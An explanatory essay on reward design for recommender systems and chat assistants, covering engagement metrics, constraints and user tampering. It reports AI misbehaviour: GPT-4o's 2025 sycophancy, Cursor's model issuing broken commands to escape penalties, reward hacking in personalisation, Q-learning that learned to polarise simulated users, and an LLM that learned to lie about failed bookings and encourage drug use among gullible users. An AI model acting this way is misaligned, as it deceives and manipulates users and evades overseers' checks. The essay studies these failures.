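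Predicted answers usually have to share the reward with behaviour. Suppose that item A earns 3 minutes of viewing and an 80% chance of "worth my time", while item B earns 5 minutes and a 40% chance. The reward is the number of minutes plus a weight w times the survey chance:

Item A: 3 + 0.8w

Item B: 5 + 0.4w

Item A wins only when 0.4w is more than 2, so w must exceed 5. The weight is the number of minutes of viewing that the designer would give up for one certain "worth my time" answer. No amount of data can determine the right value. Engineers can run the system with w at 2, 5 and 10 and measure the effect on minutes and survey answers, but someone must still decide which result is best, so choosing w is an ethical decision. A company that sets w to whatever brings in the most revenue has also made an ethical decision, in its own favour. Alternatively, designers could let users set the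 weight themselves.

The threshold of 5 also depends on scoring each item separately. If the viewer has exactly one hour, either 20 items like A or 12 like B will fill it. The viewing time is the same, but A brings an expected 16 answers of "worth my time" and B brings 4.8, so A has the higher total reward for any w above zero. With w set at 2, a bandit would choose B, while a reinforcement learner that looked an hour ahead could learn that A is better.

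Non-response can undo the choice of weight. Suppose that 10% of satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 4% of dissatisfied ones do. Among those who answer, 91% say that A was worth their time and 62.5% say the same of B. The gap between the items shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28, and A now scores higher than B only when w exceeds about 7, so a designer who chose a weight of 6 to favour A would favour B instead.

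Statisticians often correct for non-response by giving more weight to answers from groups that respond less, such as light users. That works if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group respond at the same rate, but dissatisfaction may put people off responding, and those who have already left the service don't respond at all. Paying a random sample of non-responders to reply would at least show how large the bias is.

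Feedback buttons have a similar bias. In a discussion summarised by ZenML, the makers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, worried that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data over-represent users who tend to press such buttons.

### Inferring value from many behaviours

Designers can try to infer what each behaviour reveals about what a person values, instead of choosing a weight for every signal by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for Twitter's algorithmic notifications. They treat whether the person values each notification as a hidden fact and use all the recorded behaviours as evidence of it. The reward would be the probability that the person valued the notification, given those behaviours.

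The method needs one behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They call this behaviour the anchor because it ties other behaviours to value. For example, if people press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value, and on 3% of those they clicked on, then they didn't value 30% of the clicked notifications and did value the other 70%.

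The arithmetic changes if people click on a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. If they press the button on 20% of the worthless notifications they have clicked on, the same 3% implies that only 15% of the clicked ones lacked value. Milli and colleagues met this problem in real data from three days of interactions by millions of users. When they left the link between clicking and rejecting out of their model, it gave a clicked notification a 0.316 probability of having value, below the 0.5 they had assumed for notifications in general. When they included the link, the probability rose to 0.652.

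The full model ranked behaviours plausibly. The probability of value was 0.772 for watching a video, 0.932 for replying, and 0.948 for spending more than 12 seconds on the tweet. The model also captured combinations of behaviours that a simple weighted sum would miss. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the person had opened it from a notification on their phone's home screen (0.906), but not if they were already in the app (0.641).

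This method is better than using an engineer's guesses as weights, and its assumptions can at least be inspected. Some of them are strong, though. To estimate how people treat notifications they don't value, the researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that none had any value. The high figure for replies is also hard to reconcile with the later finding that people on X often reply to posts that clash with their values. Someone who enjoys an argument may never press "See less often", and the method would then count the argument as valuable.

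Milli and colleagues deliberately reported no engagement results because, they argued, engagement can't be used to judge a measure meant to differ from it. They checked whether the probabilities made sense relative to one another and recommended further checks, such as whether the measure predicts users' survey answers and whether complaints rise after a platform adopts it. Without such checks, designers can use the method to work out what follows from their idea of value, but they can't tell whether users share that idea.

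### Breaks that increase use

A different approach keeps engagement as the reward but measures it over a longer period. Many platforms let users schedule reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose that the system should learn when to suggest a break, to maximise each person's long-term use.

They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Use feeds on the person's interest, and interest recovers when use falls. If the system never pauses, it exhausts the interest that brings people back. Let p be the share of requests at which it suggests a break instead of an item, β the pull of its recommendations, and α the rate at which the habit fades by itself. With x standing for 1/(1 − p), the long-run rate of use is proportional to:

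x − (α/β)x²

The best share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that number is negative. For someone with α/β of 0.25, predicted long-run use is 0.75 without breaks and 1 with a break at half of all requests, an increase of a third. Someone with α/β above 0.5 never gets a break, because breaks would only reduce their use.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes came from a million real film ratings. Learned breaks increased use by 5.98% compared with suggesting none. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a well-chosen threshold did nearly as well, at 5.74%, though a slightly lower threshold did harm. The simulated users followed a version of the researchers' own equations, so the experiment shows that the method can find good breaks if real people behave that way.

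The researchers argue that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected. That holds for a person who would leave the app if they scrolled endlessly. But the system's breaks and recommendations are both meant to increase use, and its formula doesn't include regret. A person who scrolls at midnight without losing interest would therefore get no breaks, however much they regretted the habit.

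In August 2025, ChatGPT also began showing break reminders during long sessions, with buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI promises to keep adjusting their timing so that they feel natural and helpful. Judging the timing by later use would lead the company to something like Saig and Rosenfeld's policy, but judging it by whether people were glad they stopped could produce quite different reminders.

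### A thumbs-up for flattery

Chat assistants also provide the best-documented case of a reward signal going wrong in use. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

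OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That can happen even if the primary signal's weight stays the same, because adding a signal makes each existing one a smaller share of the total. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the new signal, but it noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

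The release checks missed the problem for related reasons. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to win approval. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when such trials look good.

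The reward also trained a single model for all users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit every preference. Users who rewarded flattery therefore changed the answers given to people who had never asked to be flattered.

### What laboratories do with user signals now

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It said it cared less about how much time people spent than about whether they did what they came for, and that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Flattery can win return visits too, though less easily than it wins a thumbs-up. Return visits also serve OpenAI's commercial interests, because it sells subscriptions.

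An article carried by Magzter reports that, later in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that training on such signals had significantly increased the number of daily users. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that GPT-4o learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement in science or reasoning. If both reports are right, training on user signals increased use of ChatGPT without making it much more capable.

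The Decoder also cites a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking priority in the final stage of OpenAI's training. These accounts are second-hand, and OpenAI's own posts don't include the weights needed to confirm or refute them.

Cursor is more open about its signals. The company retrains its coding model on users' responses in daily work. It reports that in a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than a thumbs-up, because programmers have to keep working with the code they keep.

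The model still learned to exploit its rewards. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, it learned to issue broken commands that escaped negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. It couldn't be penalised for edits it didn't make. A feed could avoid bad survey answers in the same way, by learning which items make unhappy viewers close the app before the question appears.

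Rewards for personalised answers can also be gamed. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to adapt their answers to a written profile of the user. With an ordinary reward model, which returns a single score, the system learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised the score sharply but hardly improved the answer.

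Their remedy was a reward model that first writes a critique and then gives separate scores for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The system revises its answer in response to the critique and learns from both versions. For the smaller of their two models, this raised the win rate against GPT-4o from about 53% to 64%, as judged by another language model that agreed fairly well with three human experts. But the profiles in these tests did not belong to users of the system who could say whether the answers suited them. The three scores also need weights, which again raises the question of how to choose w.

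A reward meant for one group of users can also affect others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train that personality favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

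OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the creatures became more common by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The company also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. It removed the reward and retired the personality in March 2026. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a system rewarded for encouraging people who ask for encouragement might also start encouraging people who want criticism.

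### A price or a limit

A designer who worries about a side effect can subtract a penalty from the reward, as Facebook did for each notification it sent. A penalty sets a price, and the system will pay it whenever the action earns more than it costs. The alternative is a constraint, which the policy must satisfy however much reward breaking it would bring. In constrained reinforcement learning, the usual form is:

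maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

For example, suppose that a platform can offer either a busy feed or a calm one. The busy feed keeps people for 60 minutes a day on average, and they later regret 20% of their use. The calm feed keeps them for 50 minutes, of which they regret 5%. The platform sets a limit of 10% on regretted use, averaged across users. If a share x of users gets the busy feed, the limit requires:

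20x + 5(1 − x) ≤ 10

The largest x that satisfies this is one third. Giving a third of users the busy feed and the rest the calm one produces an average of 53.3 minutes, the highest average possible with these two feeds within the limit.

A learning system can find this mixture with a multiplier, written λ (lambda), which acts as an adjustable penalty. The system maximises minutes minus λ times the amount by which regret exceeds the limit:

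Busy feed: 60 − λ(20 − 10) = 60 − 10λ

Calm feed: 50 − λ(5 − 10) = 50 + 5λ

If λ is small, the busy feed scores higher and regret rises above 10%, so the algorithm raises λ. If λ is large, the calm feed scores higher and regret falls below 10%, so the algorithm lowers λ. Both feeds score 53.3 when λ is two thirds. The multiplier also measures how much the platform would gain from a looser limit. Raising the limit from 10% to 11% would gain it two thirds of a minute per user.

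A fixed penalty, unlike a limit, lets regret rise if a feed brings in enough extra minutes. If the penalty is one minute for each percentage point of regret, the busy feed scores 40 and the calm feed 45, so everyone gets the calm feed. If a new video format then raised the busy feed to 80 minutes with the same regret, its score would be 60 and everyone would get it. Regret would jump from 5% to 20% with the penalty unchanged. Under the 10% limit, the share of users with the busy feed would stay at one third however many minutes the new format added.

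Penalties suit burdens that people accept in moderation, such as one more notification on a busy day, while limits suit harms that extra engagement can't make up for. But a limit gives the system no reason to do better than it requires. The calm feed alone would have kept regret at 5%, but the optimiser let regret rise by the five percentage points the limit still allowed, to gain 3.3 minutes. Designers can use a penalty and a limit together to avoid this. They could also apply either one to preference shifts, once they have decided which shifts are objectionable.

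Goodhart's law applies to limits as well as to rewards. If the platform estimates regret from surveys, a policy can stay within a limit on regret either by causing less of it or by shifting it to people who don't answer surveys.

### Whom an average can sacrifice

The mixture complies with the 10% limit only because other users' lower regret offsets that of the third who regret 20% of their time. A system with data on individual users would give the busy feed to those who watch the most extra minutes per point of measured regret, rather than to a random third. Some of them may be the people who find it hardest to stop.

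If everyone responded to the feeds in the same way, the platform could instead give each person the busy feed every third day. Total viewing would be the same, and each person's daily regret would average 10%. The constraint as written does not distinguish between spreading the regret across all users and concentrating it on a third of them. The regret figure also depends on how it is calculated. The average of users' percentages is exactly 10%, but 10.6% of all minutes watched are regretted, because users with the busy feed watch for longer.

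A limit for each person would close the gap. If the platform had to give each user one feed permanently, everyone would get the calm one, and average viewing would fall from 53.3 minutes to 50. But regret is hard to measure for one person, because someone who answers two surveys a year provides far too little data to show whether they regret 9% or 15% of their use. Limits for individuals work best on things the system can count, such as notifications per day, hours of use after midnight or, in a health app, prompts per week. Facebook's controller held the overall share of notifications close to that of the old system, but this didn't protect individuals, because the overall share can stay constant while one person gets notifications all day.

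Limits for groups fall between these two. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, give an example that shows why designers may need them. A service has two equally common types of user and can't tell them apart when they arrive. Each session continues until the user dislikes something and leaves. The types like the service's two categories of content with these probabilities:

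| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

A system that looks only one step ahead always recommends category 2, which 80% of users like. Type 1 users then like an average of 3.8 items before leaving and type 2 users like 4.3, for an overall average of 4.0. A system that maximises total likes always recommends category 1, which raises the average to 19 for type 1 users, lowers it to 0.11 for type 2 users, and raises the overall average to 9.6.

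Keinan and Ben-Porat use the example to show that planning ahead can beat short-sighted recommendation. They call the average number of likes "social welfare", and by that measure the second policy is more than twice as good. But it drives away 90% of type 2 users with the first item they see, even though the reward is not a crude one, since it counts only things that people liked.

A floor for each group would prevent this. Suppose the service must give each type an average of at least two likes. It could recommend category 1 throughout about 55% of sessions, chosen at random, and category 2 throughout the rest. The overall average would fall by roughly a quarter, to about 7. Whether to accept that loss is again a question about what people owe one another, and the platform's own interest is not a reliable guide to it. Type 2 users who leave for good also disappear from the data, so an average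 over the remaining users would overstate how well the policy did.

Group limits also have problems. To enforce a limit by age or health, the platform has to know or infer those facts about people. Estimates for small groups are noisy. The people who suffer most may have nothing in common that the platform records, in which case it cannot set a group limit for them.

A simpler approach is to ban actions by removing them from the list before the policy picks one, so that it cannot choose them however high the reward. An app might never send notifications between midnight and seven, or never show betting advertisements to someone who has asked for help with gambling. A ban also holds while the system is still learning, whereas a policy that will eventually keep average regret below 10% may exceed that limit during months of exploration. But bans work only if the harm is visible in a single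 action. Each video that keeps the scroller awake may be unobjectionable, so banning particular videos would not solve the problem.

### What Kuaishou's constraints protected

Constrained reinforcement learning has run on Kuaishou, a large commercial short-video platform. Cai and colleagues frame the task of its feed as maximising total watch time while keeping other responses, such as likes, follows and shares, above set minimums. They prioritise watch time because it reflects users' attention and is closely tied to the number of people who use the app each day.

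The researchers found that the standard multiplier method worked badly here. Every video produces a watch-time signal, but a viewer may go through dozens of videos without sharing one, so watch time dominates a combined reward. In a live test, a system with such a reward raised watch time by 0.309% over Kuaishou's existing ranking model, but shares fell by 0.707% and comments by 1.313%. A survey signal would probably have too little influence as well if engineers simply added it to the reward.

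Cai and colleagues therefore first train a separate policy for each secondary response, with the sole aim of increasing that response. They then train the main policy to increase watch time while keeping the probabilities it gives to each choice close to those of the other policies. Each response also has its own value estimate and can have its own discount factor, so a designer could look weeks ahead for satisfaction and only minutes ahead for viewing time.

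In the live test, this system raised watch time by 0.379%, shares by 3.376% and downloads by 1.733%. Comments fell by 0.619%, which is less than the 1% change the researchers treat as significant for interactions. Kuaishou then adopted the system in full. The system was an engineering success, since it beat the multiplier method on every measure in the test.

It is hard to call the result a protection for users, because all the secondary goals in the live test were forms of engagement, and more sharing and downloading also benefits the platform. The final method also drops the minimums in the original formulation. It limits how far one policy may differ from another but does not guarantee any particular number of shares or comments. The researchers call its constraints "soft" and gave them all the same strength for convenience.

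The test on stored records had included one signal that clearly reflected users' interests, the "hate" button. Compared with a policy that imitated the original recommendations, one competing method cut the estimated rate of "hate" presses by 57% but lowered watch time by 7.4%. Cai and colleagues rejected it for failing the main goal. Their own method cut the presses by 19% and raised watch time by 2.2%. On those estimates, Kuaishou could have capped "hate" presses at nearly a fifth below the old level without losing watch time, but the live test left the button out.

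## When a system learns to change its users

Even a reward that measures users' reactions accurately can mislead a system, because the system can improve those reactions in two ways. It can find things that suit its users, or it can change its users so that more things suit them. In the two-song example, Song B brought in more plays by changing the listener's taste. Researchers disagree about how far real systems learn to do this, partly because they use the word "manipulation" to mean quite different things.

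### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any change that a system causes in what a person does, believes, wants or feels. Every useful recommender has some. To separate manipulation from the rest, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they depend on four criteria:

- Incentive: changing the person would increase the reward the system receives in training.
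- Intent: the system changes the person as a means to its objective, not by chance.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the change leaves the person worse off.

A system has intent in this sense if its behaviour depends on the effect it has on the person, which doesn't require a mind. If engineers retrained a music app on listeners whose tastes never changed and it still played song B, then the original app was not playing the song to change anyone's taste. A system that does something harmful once, while exploring, also lacks intent.

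Carroll and colleagues use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In their scheme, people who know about an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This doesn't fit a midnight scroller who knows exactly why the next video starts by itself and resents it. Nobody has coerced them in the usual sense, which the paper also gives, of leaving a person only one acceptable choice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, although it accepts covertness as a good proxy. In contrast, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see.

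Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition of manipulation. It seems safest to keep the word for influence that meets all four criteria, and to say which criteria are met when influence meets only some of them. User tampering requires only incentive and intent. A policy that changes people's preferences because doing so increases its reward counts as user tampering, even if it does so openly and they are glad of it afterwards.

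A music teacher has an incentive to change a pupil, because a pupil who comes to love Bach will keep paying for lessons. The teacher also plans this change. But the pupil knows this, signed up for it and is probably better off, so the teacher is persuading rather than manipulating. The teacher would be manipulating the pupil if they quietly undermined the pupil's confidence in order to sell more lessons.

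A casino also has the incentive and the intent. Its customers know that it wants their money, but fewer of them notice how free drinks and a lack of clocks affect how long they stay. Harm is easy to establish for a customer who loses the rent money, but another may set aside £50 for an evening out, lose it and go home happy. A casino can therefore manipulate some of its customers without manipulating all of them.

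A feed that nobody designed to manipulate is harder to judge. Its influence is covert almost by default, since users see the posts but not the reasons for their order. Whether it harms users depends on how it changes them, and people will disagree about which changes are harmful. The engineers' good intentions don't rule out intent in the system, because it can learn a strategy they never considered. Carroll and colleagues stress that the engineers are still responsible. The open questions are whether changing users would increase the feed's reward and whether the system has learned to change them.

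### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting user tampering in deployed systems goes like this:

1. The content people see changes their preferences.
2. Some preferences bring a system more reward than others.
3. Training over a long horizon credits an action with the rewards it brings later, including those that come from a changed preference.
4. Deployed systems have enough data, and look far enough ahead, to find strategies that exploit this.

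If all four are true, a system will tend to learn to change its users, whatever its designers intended. Experiments on people can test whether content changes preferences and whether those changes increase the system's reward. Mathematics and simulation can show what training favours. Researchers need access to a deployed system to find out what it has learned, but they rarely get that access.

### Content changes preferences

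The best evidence comes from experiments on people's real feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts containing at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, some participants had flagged posts moved far down their feeds, while others saw extra ones. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

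*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports how 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate the size of each change with at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

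That comparison overstates how certain the effect is. Both 95% intervals only narrowly exclude zero, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but their answers showed no detectable difference when they were asked afterwards about their week. The study also bears on covertness, since about 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

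For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These people were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off moved opinions by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility between the parties.

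The researchers attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed. Those who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and people keep following an account after the algorithm is turned off. By the end, the share of conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the group that had never switched. The change in whom they followed is closer to a preference shift than a survey answer is, because following an account is a choice about what to see next.

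The asymmetry may also explain the best-known null result in the field. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues recount that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments changed how much people saw from sources on their own side and also found no effect. But these experiments removed an influence that people had already been exposed to. If its effects persist in the accounts people follow, switching it off for a few months would reveal little.

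There are other possible explanations. Facebook in 2020 was a different platform from X in 2023. People who had deliberately chosen X's chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't record, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. Some attitudes probably change slowly, too. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which compared a week of X's algorithmic feed with a week of the chronological one, found that people's attitudes changed less readily than the content they saw.

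In a longer experiment, alternative feed rankings reduced polarisation. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or to one of five rankings, which altered their feeds on three platforms for six months around the 2024 election. Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation, according to the full paper, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

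The order of a feed can change people's attitudes, usually slightly, and some changes outlast the feed that caused them. But these experiments don't test whether a system can learn to manipulate its users. In two of them, researchers chose the new order. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm, but not why it favoured conservative posts. It may have favoured them because they attracted more clicks, or because of decisions by the company. Either would produce the same shift in opinion without the system having learned to cause it.

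### Some preferences bring more reward

Some users are plainly more rewarding to a system than others. A platform with a thousand hours of football and one of opera gets more viewing time from football fans. The argument needs the stronger premise that the system could gain by making its existing users more rewarding. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making people easier to predict. A system rewarded for clicks themselves gains from predictability only if it leads to more clicks, since someone who reliably ignores everything is also easy to predict.

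The usual example is a system that makes users politically hostile to increase engagement, but the evidence for this is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Their reranking also had no significant effect on engagement. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. If calmer users engage as much as angry ones, making users angry would not help a system maximise engagement.

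These null results don't rule out an effect. Among people who saw extra hostile posts, the repost rate was 1.07%, against 0.52% in the control group, and the like rate was 5.5%, against 4.5%. With 529 people in that half of the study, differences of this size could be chance. Kuaishou, by contrast, treats a change of about 0.1% in watch time as highly significant, because it tests on millions of people. A platform could therefore learn from differences far too small for academics to detect. Averages can also hide a minority of users for whom a change would bring the platform a large gain.

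The premise is easier to accept for habits and attachments than for political opinions, because it does not require a theory about polarisation. On Kuaishou, for example, a viewer who has started sending creators paid gifts is clearly worth more to the company than one who only watches.

### Training credits the change

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the most careful account of how training could favour changing users. They draw a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A naive diagram would contain only the recommendations, the user's recorded behaviour and the rewards, and would leave out the user's interests. To show why these matter, they imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob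 because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next.

The diagram therefore needs another variable for the opinions and interests that the system can't observe. Recommendations can affect these as well, which creates two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

Recommendation → recorded reaction → reward

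Recommendation → hidden opinions → later reactions → later reward

The system can earn reward by showing people things they already like or by changing what they like. Designers want it to do the first, but if it is trained to maximise the sum of rewards, that sum doesn't distinguish between the two. The system doesn't need a model of anyone's opinions to change them, since it only has to learn that some sequences of recommendations end in more clicks.

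A route in the diagram makes user tampering possible, but a system may not use it. To test whether it does, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing the system's policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies recommend different things in at least one situation, the real policy exploits user tampering. The definition doesn't require harm, so it would cover a music app that had learned to play song B for the sake of later plays.

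They then ran a simulation to see whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper. The recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost fully. There are five kinds of user, each with their own chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
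|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The researchers also built in a rule about polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the rule multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while centrists don't change.

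Suppose the factor is always 1.2. A recommender that shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles gets an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it starts with four right-wing articles, those get an average of only 0.4 clicks in total, but they raise the chance of a click on each of the remaining 26 articles to 0.75. The average total is then 0.4 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks.

The algorithm, called Q-learning, learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's political leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter, although few users clicked on them, and left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked. The same pattern appeared with users who were not part of its training.

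Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder policy, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to the one with the best record. It earned similar rewards, and from this they infer that policies that don't exploit tampering can do about as well. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.2, three are enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of a click from 0.4 to about 0.69. Some of the crude policy's success may therefore come from polarising users by accident.

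The simulation tests learned manipulation on simulated users whose responses the researchers specified. It shows that if opposing articles polarise people and polarised people click more, a long-horizon system will learn to exploit this. It can't show that real people respond this way. In field experiments that Piccardi and colleagues cite, showing people more content from the other side reduced polarisation in one case and increased it in another.

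### When short horizons fail to help

Krueger and colleagues accept that shortening a system's horizon can hide the incentive to change users from the learner, but they show that the incentive remains. Even with a discount factor of 0, which gives the system no credit for later clicks, other parts of the training process can expose the incentive.

Researchers tested this with a simple game in which a program can give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its current score should never make this trade, and under ordinary training the programs almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this change, the programs often learned to make the trade. Each one still had a discount factor of 0, which means its own training ignored future rewards,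 but programs that happened to make the trade tended to have higher scores when they were compared, so the copying spread this behaviour.

This can also go wrong without selection. In three out of five runs with no selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept giving up immediate reward for a later benefit 80 to 90% of the time. The algorithm usually repeated its last choice, so one sacrifice tended to follow another, and it attributed the benefit of the earlier sacrifice to the later one.

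Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic. Selecting among 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training did, and changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems can't exploit the incentive. The researchers again built the influence into the simulated readers, so the experiment adds evidence only about the effect of selection.

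Companies select in a similar way when they try several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the best results. If one version happens to make people more dependent on the app, it will do well in a long enough test, even if it was not built to optimise for long-term effects, and the company will adopt it without knowing why it won. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about systems that predict clicks without reinforcement learning. The process of choosing between click predictors may reward changing users, even though each predictor is not rewarded for this in training.

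### Learning whom to manipulate

A chat assistant can adapt to one person within a conversation, so training on users' feedback may teach it whom to influence as well as how. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model.

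The conversations covered four situations. In therapy-like talks, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs. In the booking task, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. In the third situation, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they raised political questions.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of their trips. When they were unsure about a risky choice, it left out the drawbacks, because those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation.

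The last of the four situations is the closest to user tampering, because the model earned more reward by changing what people did next. Williams and colleagues call that part of the set-up unrealistic. In the therapy-like conversations, the users wanted encouragement from the start, so the model was exploiting an existing weakness.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. The background information described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even without being told outright that they were gullible. The model earns the highest total reward by treating each group in the way that wins its approval.

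Such behaviour is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse than the original. Mixing in safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, filtering stopped the lying but left the model steering people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

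The study involved no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real people give such feedback, which is hard to deny. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. More surprisingly, training over as many as ten turns added little further harm, because it became unstable. The study therefore shows that a system can learn to manipulate without looking far ahead. It does not show that longer horizons make matters worse, though the researchers expect them to once training methods improve.

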